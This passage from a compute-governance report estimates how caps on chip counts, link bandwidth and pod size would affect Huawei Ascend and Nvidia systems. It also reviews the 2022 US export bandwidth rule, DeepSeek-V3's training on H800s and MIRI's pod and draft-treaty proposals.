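Epoch AI adds that slow links matter less for this work, citing Huawei's claim that 96% of the messages are only two bytes long. That figure probably includes control signals, since Zuo and colleagues give 7.5 kilobytes for each token sent to an expert and 14 for each result sent back. Their timings still support Epoch's broader point. Sending 128 tokens to eight experts each moves about 8 megabytes, which would take 45 microseconds at a die's nominal link speed. The measured time was 152 microseconds, so most of the time went on starting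 and coordinating the messages. A cap that halved link bandwidth would add perhaps 45 microseconds to this step, far less than doubling its time.

If a cap limited domains to 72 chips, a domain of Ascends doing the same job would have 144 dies. DeepSeek's own service spreads the model over 144 Nvidia chips, each holding three experts per layer, so Huawei could use the same layout inside a capped domain. Each die would then have to read two more experts per layer than it does now.

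The model has 671 gigabytes of parameters in 61 layers of 256 experts, so each expert takes up about 43 megabytes, which a die can read in 27 microseconds. The die has to read each expert twice, once for each half of the batch, so the two additional experts add about 110 microseconds to the 1,260 that each layer takes. This would reduce output by up to 8%. The extra experts would also take up about 5 of the die's 64 gigabytes of memory, leaving less room for users' conversations. A total loss of about 10% is a reasonable upper estimate for this model at ordinary reply speeds.

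The disadvantage would be greater for larger models. A system serving many users at once has to read nearly all of a model's parameters to produce the next token for each of them. The next table gives the shortest time each system could take to do this with 8-bit parameters, based on memory bandwidth alone.

| Parameters | 72 Ascend 910Cs | 384 Ascend 910Cs | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 billion | 2.9 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.2 ms |
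| 1.6 trillion | 6.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 2.8 ms |
| 5 trillion | 22 ms | 4.1 ms | 8.7 ms |
| 10 trillion | does not fit | 8.1 ms | 17 ms |

In their strictest test, Zuo and colleagues required less than 15 milliseconds per token. Their software guesses one token ahead and produces an assumed average of 1.7 tokens per pass through the model, so a pass can take about 25 milliseconds. With a model of 5 trillion parameters, 72 Ascend chips would need 22 milliseconds just to read the parameters, leaving almost no time for computation and communication. The full CloudMatrix 384 and the Nvidia rack would have time to spare.

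Even on the full system, tightening the latency limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds cut output from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second per chip. A capped developer could spread a large model over several domains, as DeepSeek does with servers of eight chips, or store the parameters in fewer bits. If neither worked well enough, the developer could not offer fast replies from that model at all.

### Estimated losses for a job

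The ranges below show how much output an Ascend 910C system might lose compared with a full 384-chip domain. They are estimates drawn from the calculations and indirect comparisons above, not measurements.

| Job | Cap of 72 chips | Cap of 8 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0–5% | 0–20% |
| Serving a model like DeepSeek-R1 at ordinary speed | 0–10% | 0–30% |
| Serving a model of several trillion parameters with very fast replies | up to the whole job | up to the whole job |

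A cap of 72 chips should make little difference to training, because the 26-chip tensor group in the Llama example and Pangu's 32-chip expert groups both fit within it. The 5% estimate allows for models with wider expert groups. For training with domains of eight, the upper end of the range comes from the pipeline example, in which the developer adds copies of the model until the batch is too small for the number of copies. For serving with domains of eight, the upper end reflects Huawei's most favourable comparison with Nvidia clusters and the worst case for stored data.

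In the central fleet estimate, a cap of 72 affects about 16% of China's compute, the part in 910C supernodes and Ascend 950DT systems. If every job on those chips lost 10% of its output, the national fleet would lose 1.6%, compared with the 14% loss of domain size. The same cap affects about 22% of the American fleet, mainly Google's TPUs. A 10% loss there would reduce the American fleet's output by 2.2%, but the figures for Ascends may not apply to TPUs, whose networks and software are very different.

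Nearly all the Ascend measurements come from Huawei, which sells the hardware. Its partner SiliconFlow helped optimize and test the serving system. Epoch AI thinks there is too little evidence from production workloads to assume that large systems make up for weaker chips. Zuo and colleagues timed the exchanges between experts on 8 to 256 dies, but their decode results for the whole model come from the 320-die group. No one appears to have published a test of the same Ascend job on domains of 8, 72 and 384 chips. The owner of a CloudMatrix 384 could run one by confining the heaviest traffic to smaller groups and sending the rest over the scale-out network.

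## A bandwidth limit that was tried: the US export threshold of 2022

For thirteen months, until the government dropped the bandwidth threshold, the main US test for exporting advanced AI chips to China depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The test applied to single chips rather than domains, and it restricted sales but not what anyone could build. US export controls have set other limits on chip-to-chip bandwidth, but this one shaped the chips that Nvidia sold to China and how DeepSeek trained on them.

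### The test of October 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions. First, its transfer rate had to reach 600 GB/s, counting both directions and every connection except those to working memory. Second, its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to reach 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second meets the second condition.

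Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until the H100 arrived, was just above the threshold for performance and exactly at the threshold for link bandwidth. The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a chip exportable by weakening either feature. It reduced the link bandwidth, and sold China the A800 in place of the A100 and the H800 in place of the H100.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Performance score | Links, both directions |
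|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s |
| H20 (introduced later) | 148 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s |

The H800 scored more than three times the performance threshold and was still legal to sell. (Its connection to the server's main processor adds up to 128 GB/s, which brings the total to 528, still under the limit.)

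The same rule had a lower tier for exports to countries such as Iran and North Korea. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor*, that tier covered any chip that reached either 8 trillion operations a second or 150 GB/s, so a fast chip with slower links still fell under it.

Two other details of the wording would matter in a treaty. The limit covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden rate, so Nvidia could not comply by using a setting that customers could undo. Similar wording in a domain cap would cover pods that Google had divided only by resetting its optical switches. The bureau also used the highest transfer rate given in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, which makes a chip easy to classify but relies on the manufacturer's honesty.

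### Why the bureau dropped the bandwidth test

In October 2023 the bureau removed the bandwidth condition. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is more specific. It explains that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That passage names no products, but the description fits the A800 and H800. (One reply to a commenter in the same document says that the bureau kept the transfer-rate condition. The new thresholds contain no such condition, so the reply appears to be a mistake.)

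The new test restricts any chip with a "total processing performance" of at least 4,800, which is essentially the old score with a clearer calculation. It covers the A800 and H800 because they have the same score as the A100 and H100. A chip that scores at least 1,600 is also restricted if its "performance density", roughly the score divided by the die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92.

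The density condition addresses the substitution that Huawei relies on. The bureau wanted to stop buyers from buying more, smaller chips that would be equally powerful when combined, or, as an official quoted by Export Compliance Daily put it, chips that buyers "string" together. If Nvidia had cut the A100, whose die measures 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, under the main threshold, but its density would still be 6.04, so the rule would restrict it. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and would not be restricted. The bureau therefore responded to the use of many weak chips by limiting the chips' performance and density, not the links between them.

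### Links in later rules

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, reversed the earlier compromise of strong compute and weak links. It has full-speed links of 900 GB/s but only 15% of the H100's 16-bit compute. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, where a second band of the 2023 rule begins. That band also covers chips that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2, but the H20's density is about 2.9. Within about a year, Nvidia had sold China the earlier chip and designed the H20, each to fit the rule in force at the time.

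The government responded by regulating interconnect bandwidth again, this time through a notice to the company. NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a filing to investors that officials now required an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Their stated concern was that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer.

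The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy in January 2026. Officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, although its links run at 900 GB/s, 50% above the 2022 limit. The policy sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, but the exporter has to declare it and an independent American laboratory has to confirm it on a sample from each shipment.

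This rule has the most careful definition of link bandwidth in the series. The definition covers both directions of all a chip's inputs and outputs but excludes traffic between dies in the same package. The rule also excludes memory reached over the interconnect from the memory figure if the interconnect figure includes it. A designer could in principle exploit this by moving memory traffic from the capped category to the uncapped one.

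The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if a data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The total can come from one site or from "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads. A Blackwell chip scores 40,000, so 300 of them, slightly more than four NVL72 racks, reach the threshold whether they form one domain or forty.

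### How DeepSeek trained V3 on reduced links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in servers of eight. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours for the main run, or 54 days, and 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, the run needed about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 35% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak. Huawei reported 30% for its 718-billion-parameter model, Pangu Ultra MoE. DeepSeek's figure is somewhat high by comparison because it did much of the arithmetic with faster 8-bit numbers.

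In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that they avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's links made it inefficient. To compensate for those links, they gave each server eight network cards of 400 gigabits a second, one per chip. They also wrote a pipeline schedule, DualPipe, that moves tokens between experts while the chips compute.

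DeepSeek also changed the model itself to limit traffic between servers. Each token goes to eight experts, which could be on eight different servers, but DeepSeek restricted them to at most four. The token crosses the slow network once for each server, and the fast links inside the server carry it to the right chips. The communication software also occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, so the model couldn't use them for its own arithmetic.

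Only some of these choices were a response to the export rule. The four-server limit is an adaptation to domains of eight chips. It would have been useful on an H100 cluster too, because with the same network cards the connections between servers would have been equally slow. The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is the one most clearly due to the reduced links.

That decision was also easier for DeepSeek than for the developer of a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, which has no experts to spread over the chips. In the earlier Llama example, the arithmetic would take eight H100s 0.84 seconds and the tensor traffic 0.26 seconds. On eight H800s, the traffic would take 0.59 seconds. If the software overlapped none of this traffic with the arithmetic, the H800s would take 30% longer overall.

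The episode is good evidence that skilled engineers can train a leading model after losing more than half of their chips' link bandwidth, but weak evidence about how a domain cap would affect Huawei. The H800 kept all of the H100's compute, so DeepSeek did not need extra chips to make up for slow ones, and its domains held eight chips, as in an ordinary H100 server. Huawei's chips are already slow, and a domain cap would stop it from joining enough of them to compensate. No one has published a matching V3 run on H100s, which would show how much time the reduced links added. V3 is also a training result, while the strongest case for large domains is fast replies from very large models.

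### A cap on each chip's links

Suppose a treaty revived the US figure and limited each chip's domain links to 600 GB/s, counting both directions together. The table shows the share of link bandwidth each chip would lose. For the 910C, the lower speed is SemiAnalysis's estimate, and the higher one is based on the 392 GB/s in each direction that Huawei's engineers report. For the 950DT, the range runs from the figure on Huawei's product page to the one in its roadmap.

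| Chip | Link bandwidth, both directions | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 700–784 GB/s | 14–23% |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 1,800 GB/s | 67% |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,680–2,000 GB/s | 64–70% |
| Google TPU 8t | 2,400 GB/s | 75% |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3,600 GB/s | 83% |

In each generation the stronger chip loses more, the reverse of what happens under a count cap. The difference is smaller for the newer pair, because Huawei raised its link speed two- to threefold between the 910C and the 950DT while Nvidia doubled its own.

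The loss of useful work would also be uneven. In the Llama example, eight Blackwell chips and 26 Ascend 910Cs have equal compute, and each group needs about 0.33 seconds for the arithmetic. The cap would raise communication time from 0.13 to 0.39 seconds for the Blackwell group and from 0.37 to 0.43 for the Ascend group. If communication did not overlap with the arithmetic, the Blackwell group would take 57% longer and the Ascend group 9% longer. Nvidia's lead on this job would shrink from about 0.24 seconds to about 0.04.

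Nvidia's chips would fall behind Ascends in larger groups under the cap. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for the smallest useful slice implies that 64 Blackwell chips, with a total of 160 petaFLOP/s, can now share one of Llama's largest layers. The cap would reduce that to seven chips with 18 petaFLOP/s. The number of Ascends would fall only from 99 to 73, and their total compute from 77 to 57 petaFLOP/s. In this formula, the compute that can usefully share a layer varies with *b*<sup>2</sup>/*q*, where *b* is each chip's bandwidth and *q* is its compute, so the slower chip has the advantage once the treaty makes *b* equal for everyone. These are theoretical limits that ignore delay, and a developer could avoid part of the problem by using experts, as DeepSeek did.

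A Chinese negotiator could therefore propose 600 GB/s as a neutral limit, since Washington once wrote that number into law. The limit would burden American chips more than Chinese ones, so the United States would have good reason to refuse.

Nvidia could also respond by changing its packages. If it sold Blackwell's two dies separately, each would get its own 600 GB/s allowance, doubling the permitted bandwidth per unit of compute. But the two dies would then have to exchange data over the capped links. If the treaty exempted traffic inside a package, as the 2026 American definition does, a company might prefer to put more dies in each package. Which response works better depends on how much of a job's traffic stays between neighbouring dies.

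### A cap on the domain's total bandwidth

A treaty could instead limit the total bandwidth of all the links in a domain. If the limit were 64.8 TB/s in one direction, which is the total for Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the NVL72, that rack would comply unchanged. At present link speeds, Huawei could connect 165 to 185 Ascend 910Cs, which together have about 130 to 145 petaFLOP/s. It would lose 52% to 57% of a CloudMatrix 384's compute, compared with 81% under a cap of 72 chips.

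Huawei does better under a bandwidth cap than under the count cap because an Ascend uses less of the allowance than a Blackwell chip does. An Ascend has 31% of a Blackwell's compute and 39% to 44% of its link bandwidth, so about two and a half Ascends fit in the place of one Blackwell and together provide 72% to 80% of its compute.

Huawei wouldn't have to remove any chips, either, because it could comply with a limit on *nb* by reducing *b*. It could keep all 384 Ascends if it cut their links to about 169 GB/s in one direction. For DeepSeek-R1, the slower links would add roughly 135 microseconds to the 1,260 that each layer takes, if the software hid none of the delay. Output would fall by about 10%, which is also the upper estimate for a cap of 72 chips. But the domain would keep all 49 TB of its memory and that memory's combined speed. It could still give fast replies from a model of 5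 trillion parameters, which 72 Ascends could barely read from memory in time. Training with large tensor groups would slow down more than inference. A limit on *nb* would let a company reduce either chips or bandwidth, whichever hurt its work less, while a count cap would only let it reduce chips.

The same cap affects the newer chips differently. At full link speed, it would allow 36 Rubin chips with 1,260 petaFLOP/s at FP4, half of the present rack. It would allow 64 to 77 Ascend 950DTs with about 130 petaFLOP/s, so the machine that Huawei showed in Shanghai would lose 92% to 94% of its chips, practically the same loss as under a cap of 72 chips. A cap on total bandwidth allows less compute when chips have high link bandwidth relative to their compute, as in Huawei's new design.

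Such a cap would also need to state whether it counts bandwidth in one direction or both. If negotiators copied Nvidia's two-way figure of 130 TB/s into the treaty and inspectors measured only one direction, Huawei could join 331 to 370 of its 384 chips at full speed, and the cap would hardly bind.

### Why the unit decides who loses

When a cap on domain size binds both sides, the compute each side has left depends on how much it gets from one unit of the capped quantity. Under a cap on the number of chips, that is compute per chip, *q*, and the ratio of the 910C to Blackwell is 0.31. Under a cap on total bandwidth, it is compute per unit of bandwidth, *q*/*b*, and the ratio rises to between 0.72 and 0.80. For the Ascend 950 and Rubin, switching from a chip cap to a bandwidth cap raises the ratio only from 0.06 to about 0.10, because Rubin's advantage in compute is much larger than its advantage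 in links.

A cap on each chip's bandwidth does not change *n* or *q*. It limits link speed, where the American chips are ahead, and leaves Huawei free to add chips. Huawei's design has many chips and a large total bandwidth, but comparatively slow individual links. A limit on chip count or total bandwidth therefore mainly constrains Huawei, while a limit on link speed mainly constrains Nvidia and Google.

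## Proposals to confine chips in pods, and the H100-equivalent threshold

The caps considered so far don't restrict the scale-out network, so a company loses some efficiency but keeps its compute. Some researchers have proposed a stricter limit, which would confine chips to pods that can exchange almost no data with anything outside. This would stop Huawei from selling the eight groups of an Atlas 950 as eight domains and then joining them with fast switches. But pod size would matter much more than domain size did, and it isn't always clear whether the proposed size is a number of chips or an amount of compute.

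### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organization, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. Each chip is authorized to communicate only with the other chips in its pod, and a secure hardware component authenticates the connections. The chips test for changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip, and stop working if they find any. Chips in large clusters break fairly often, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements. This would be a greater nuisance for an operator who uses many weak chips.

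O'Gara and colleagues also describe an "adjustable cap", in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with no more than a permitted number of other chips. A regulator can raise or lower that number depending on what the operator is permitted to do. In principle, the regulator could let an Ascend owner connect more chips than a Blackwell owner, though O'Gara and colleagues don't suggest this.

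Neither version is easy to secure. An attacker who compromised a few devices could use them as a bridge between pods without breaking into every chip. Data could also travel between pods through the servers' ordinary processors.

### Why 128 chips and one megabit a second

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version for chips already in use. Both authors were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI. The owner of a data centre would install network equipment with a physical switch that can cut the speed at which data leaves the pod from a normal rate, such as 400 gigabits a second, to about 1 megabit a second. Inspectors and cameras can check the cables and the switch without seeing anyone's models, code or data.

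The 2022 US rule set a 600 GB/s limit on each chip's own links, whereas the pod limit applies only to links that leave the pod. A pod can contain several domains, provided they communicate only with each other.

Scher and Thiergart chose a pod size of 128 because Meta used 128 H100s for each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. They reason that about ten chips are enough to hold one of the best models of 2024, but that running it on a larger group, perhaps around 128, is considerably more efficient. A much larger pod would risk allowing large training runs inside it.

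They then looked for a connection speed that would let a pod serve users but not train a model together with other pods. In training, the copies of the model exchange corrections for every parameter, while a pod that only runs the model receives and sends text, which is far less data.

| Activity | Assumption | Data rate per pod, each direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 405 billion corrections of 16 bits, every 6.2 seconds | 131 GB/s |
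| Low-communication training | A hundredth of the data, a hundredth as often | 13.1 MB/s |
| Running the model | 40,000 tokens of prompts a second, 17 bits each | 85 KB/s |
| Proposed limit | | 125 KB/s (1 megabit a second) |

The limit is slightly above what running the model needs and about a hundredth of what the less demanding kind of training needs. Scher and Thiergart checked whether a developer could get around the limit by putting the pipeline stages of a huge model in different pods. Even if the developer compressed the traffic 100-fold, only about 1,250 tokens a second would get through, roughly 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's training run.

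Loading Llama into a pod over such a slow connection would take 75 days, so the proposal would let the owner switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The slow connection might also force operators to give up generating images and video in most pods. The proposal also suggests enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone might be enough for training.

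Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative, and their proposed bandwidth limit already looks too low for running models. Huawei's engineers measured DeepSeek-R1 processing 6,688 prompt tokens a second per Ascend 910C. At 17 bits per token, 128 such chips would need about 1.8 MB/s, nearly 15 times the proposed limit. Compression would help, and Scher and Thiergart expect that it could shrink the text a great deal. Without it, a fixed limit would restrict fast chips before slow ones, because fast chips process more text. This small disadvantage for the state with better chips is easy to remove, unlike the effect of the pod's size.

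### The 2026 prototype

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried the idea on real hardware, under Scher's supervision. They rented two servers with two Nvidia A100s each, connected them with an ordinary 100-gigabit network and recorded the traffic between them.

| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, or a small model with experts | 2–3 GB/s |
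| Generating text with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters | about 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Low-communication training, one exchange every 500 steps | bursts of 150–200 MB/s, with silence in between |

Generating short videos produced less traffic than generating images, because each video takes so long to compute. An alarm set at 1 MB/s went off for every training run and for none of the serving jobs, except when a server loaded a model.

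The prototype raised alarms, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 MB/s would also keep ordinary training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. By their figures, the ordinary run sent more than 10 terabytes between the servers, which would take at least 116 days at that rate, while the low-communication run sent only about 100 gigabytes, which would take 28 hours. Improvements in low-communication training may therefore weaken limits between pods, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues warn in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025).

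The authors acknowledge other weaknesses. The monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify its reports. It samples only every 15 seconds, so the owner could also hide short bursts. (They mention a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo, which limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors.) Four older chips without fast links are also a poor stand-in for a commercial cluster. They estimate that a group of 72 modern chips serving DeepSeek-R1 could need 1.4 MB/s, more than the limit they recommend.

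Some training may not produce the traffic that would reveal it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, consists largely of running the model, and other methods adjust only a small share of the parameters. The mechanism also does not prevent training that fits inside one pod.

### When the pod is the whole job

Training can continue inside a pod but can't easily extend beyond it, so the pod limits how much compute a developer can apply to one model. This changes how much a limit on the number of chips restricts the weaker party.

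Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and achieves 40% utilization. The run takes 90 days on 128 GB200 chips, with 2.5 petaFLOP/s each at BF16. A rival using Ascend 910Cs needs 410 to finish in the same time.

An ordinary domain cap of 128 chips would slow the rival only slightly, since the rival could spread the 410 Ascends over four domains and connect them with a scale-out network. At a loss of 5%, the upper estimate for a cap of 72, the run would take 95 days.

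If the treaty also limits traffic between the four groups to 125 KB/s, sending a single set of corrections for a model the size of Llama would take 75 days. With ordinary training methods, the rival would have to leave out 282 of its 410 chips and train on the remaining 128, which would take 289 days. The pod limit therefore removes 69% of the rival's compute, while the domain cap reduces the job's output by at most 5%.

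In general, a run of *F* operations on *N* chips takes

time = *F* / (*u* × *N* × *q*)

where *u* is utilization and *q* is the compute of one chip. With equal *N* and *u*, only the chip-quality ratio remains, as under a count cap that binds both companies, so the Ascend run takes 3.2 times as long as the Blackwell run. With a free scale-out network the rival could change *N*, but in a pod the treaty fixes it.

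The difference can determine whether a project is worth starting. A pod of 128 GB200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run of 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 298 days, but a pod of 128 Ascends would need more than two and a half years.

These times depend on practical details. If the Ascends achieved only the 30% utilization that Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, they would need 386 days for the run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An Nvidia customer might not want to split a second rack to reach 128 chips. A pod of one NVL72 rack would need 161 days, which is still much faster than the Ascend pod.

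Confining chips to pods affects serving less. Huawei's test of DeepSeek-R1 used 256 chips, and an operator could halve that system to fit a pod, with 48 chips for reading prompts and 80 for writing answers. Each die in the chips that write answers would then hold two experts per layer instead of one, which would reduce output by about 4% by the method used for the cap of 72. A model of 10 trillion parameters would be harder to serve. 128 Ascends would need 24 milliseconds just to read its parameters once, compared with 10 for 128 Blackwells, and the strictest reply time that Huawei tested allows about 25 milliseconds for the whole pass. The limit between pods also rules out spreading the model over several groups of chips.

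### What pods do to the national gap

Confining chips to pods of 128, however, would narrow the United States' lead over China in the size of training runs. If each country put its whole current fleet into one training run, the American run would be about 17 times as large. If each run were confined to one 128-chip pod, with GB200s in the American pod and Ascend 910Cs in the Chinese one, the American run would be only 3.2 times as large. Both countries would lose nearly all of their capacity for large runs, but the United States would lose more because it has more now.

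This advantage for China would shrink as American chips improved. A Rubin chip has 17.5 times the 4-bit compute of an Ascend 950, so if both sides could train at that precision, the gap between their 128-chip pods would be about as wide as the gap between their fleets. The Chinese government might therefore welcome pods in general but object strongly to measuring their size by the number of chips.

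Pods would also make chip quality matter more to China than quantity, because a developer could use only 128 chips at a time. China's existing Nvidia chips would become its natural choice for training, and 128 full-strength H100s would finish the run in 229 days instead of 289. Two smuggled GB200 racks would match an American pod. Chinese developers would therefore have a stronger reason to smuggle, and Huawei would have a stronger reason to improve its chips instead of its networks.

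### A pod of 128 H100-equivalents

Scher and Thiergart's summary gives the example of "128 chips with high bandwidth interconnect to each other", while their calculation uses 128 H100s. These are equivalent if everyone owns H100s, but they lead to very different treaties for other chips, since the second could mean any group of chips with the combined compute of 128 H100s, about 127 petaFLOP/s at BF16.

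The table compares the two readings for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations at 40% utilization.

| Chip | Compute of 128 chips (petaFLOP/s) | Days on 128 chips | Chips in 128 H100-equivalents | Days on 128 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 320 | 90 | 50 | 231 |
| H100 | 127 | 229 | 128 | 229 |
| Ascend 910C | 100 | 289 | 162 | 229 |
| Ascend 950 | 63 | 461 | 258 | 229 |

Under the second reading, the training times differ by only two days, because chip counts are rounded down to whole numbers. Huawei can again make up for weaker chips by using more of them, up to the common limit. The choice of reading matters even more for the Ascend 950, which would need 461 days if the treaty counted chips.

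To reach this equality, the United States has to accept a pod of 50 Blackwells instead of 128, which is fewer than a single rack contains. Huawei's domain would still shrink proportionally more than Nvidia's, falling 58% from its present 384 chips to 162, while Nvidia's would fall 31%, from 72 to 50. The two sides could therefore still argue about who sacrifices more, but they could train models of the same size in a given time.

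The times match only if the chips achieve equal utilization. With Ascends at 30% and Blackwells at 40%, the Ascend pod would need about 305 days. H100-equivalents also ignore memory and the links between chips, which weakens them as a treaty unit.

### The draft agreement's threshold

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty from MIRI that the United States and China would lead. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, and sets one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

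The draft permits clusters above 16 H100-equivalents but requires governments to keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor their use. Groups of up to 16 H100s, 6 GB200s or 20 Ascend 910Cs may remain unmonitored. The draft's examples of covered clusters include the GB200 NVL72, at about 182 H100-equivalents, and the CloudMatrix 384, at about 303.

The threshold applies to total compute, regardless of the number of chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 18 H100-equivalents, so its owner would have to declare it. The owner of two eight-chip Ascend 910C servers would not have to declare them, because together they have fewer than 13 H100-equivalents.

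It also avoids the dispute over where a scale-up domain ends. Under the treaty, chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the bandwidth between their servers adds up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Splitting a CloudMatrix 384 into small domains or slowing the connections between its parts would therefore not take it outside the treaty.

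The actual restriction on training is separate. It applies to the total number of operations:

- Runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations are illegal.
- Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> need approval and monitoring.
- Further training of models that existed before the agreement must not exceed 10<sup>23</sup>.

These limits don't penalize Huawei's strategy, because a developer with weak chips may use as many as it needs to reach the permitted total of operations. The limits do freeze capability, but they do so openly. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many operations as their draft would allow.

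The figure of 16 is meant to slow secret violations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50% utilization would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. On the same assumptions, a pod of 128 H100-equivalents would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in three months. Scher and Thiergart's pods therefore could not enforce the draft's main limit by themselves, and inspectors would still have to check what happens inside them.

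Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and say that the threshold might have to fall to 8. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the companion draft for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also uses 16 and notes that this is twice the limit the book describes as clearly safe. In Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China can each veto changes to the threshold, but urgent changes can last 30 days without their approval.

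### What the authors say about unequal chips

The discussions of pods include no rule for adjusting pod size to weaker or stronger chips. Scher and Thiergart expect pod size to vary with the operator's work rather than with the quality of the hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only one type of chip.

O'Gara and colleagues come closer when they list "How can heterogeneous devices be identified in a secure way?" as an open research question. They point out that data centres mix equipment from different suppliers, and ask how a system can verify which devices belong to a cluster. Any rule that allowed more Ascends than Blackwells would need such a method, because an owner could otherwise pass off strong chips as weak ones. But they don't ask how many of each kind a fair rule would permit.

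Scher and colleagues measure compute because "the most relevant metric in various chip designs is how quickly they perform operations". They say memory matters too, but less. They want to find every cluster capable of dangerous training, so they need a unit that works for all chips. They don't present this unit as a concession to the country with weaker chips, although it would be one in effect if negotiators used it to set the size of a pod.

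## Ways to normalize a domain cap, and which of them freeze capability

A treaty could normalize a domain cap, or adjust it for differences between the two sides' hardware, by measuring the limit in compute instead of chips. It could also cap a domain's total bandwidth, tie bandwidth to compute, cut every party by the same percentage, or allow each party just enough hardware for an agreed task. These methods give very different results on the same machines, even though they all sound neutral, and the results change again when new chips arrive.

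### Six designs on four systems

The older systems compared below are Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72. The newer ones are the Atlas 950, in the 1,024-chip form Huawei showed in Shanghai, and the Rubin NVL72. A fixed cap has to use the same precision for every generation, so all compute figures are for 4-bit work, except that the Ascend 910C is counted at its 8-bit rate because it has no 4-bit format. Each Ascend 910C provides 1.5 petaFLOP/s, each Ascend 950 provides 2, each chip in the GB300 rack provides 15, and each Rubin chip provides 35.

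As before, *n* is the number of chips in a domain, *q* the compute of one chip and *b* its link bandwidth in one direction. *r* is the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. Every limit except the percentage cut is set at the GB300 rack's figure, so Nvidia's older system exactly meets those limits. Each cell gives the number of chips left in a domain, with their petaFLOP/s in brackets. The last column gives Huawei's domain compute as a multiple of Nvidia's, first for the older pair of systems and then for the newer pair. The designs are hypothetical, and the results are calculated from published specifications.

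| Design | Limit | CloudMatrix 384 | GB300 NVL72 | Atlas 950 | Rubin NVL72 | Huawei / Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | none | 384 (576) | 72 (1,080) | 1,024 (2,048) | 72 (2,520) | 0.53, then 0.81 |
| Equal chip count | *n* ≤ 72 | 72 (108) | 72 (1,080) | 72 (144) | 72 (2,520) | 0.10, then 0.06 |
| Equal domain compute | *nq* ≤ 1,080 petaFLOP/s | 384 (576) | 72 (1,080) | 540 (1,080) | 30 (1,050) | 0.53, then 1.03 |
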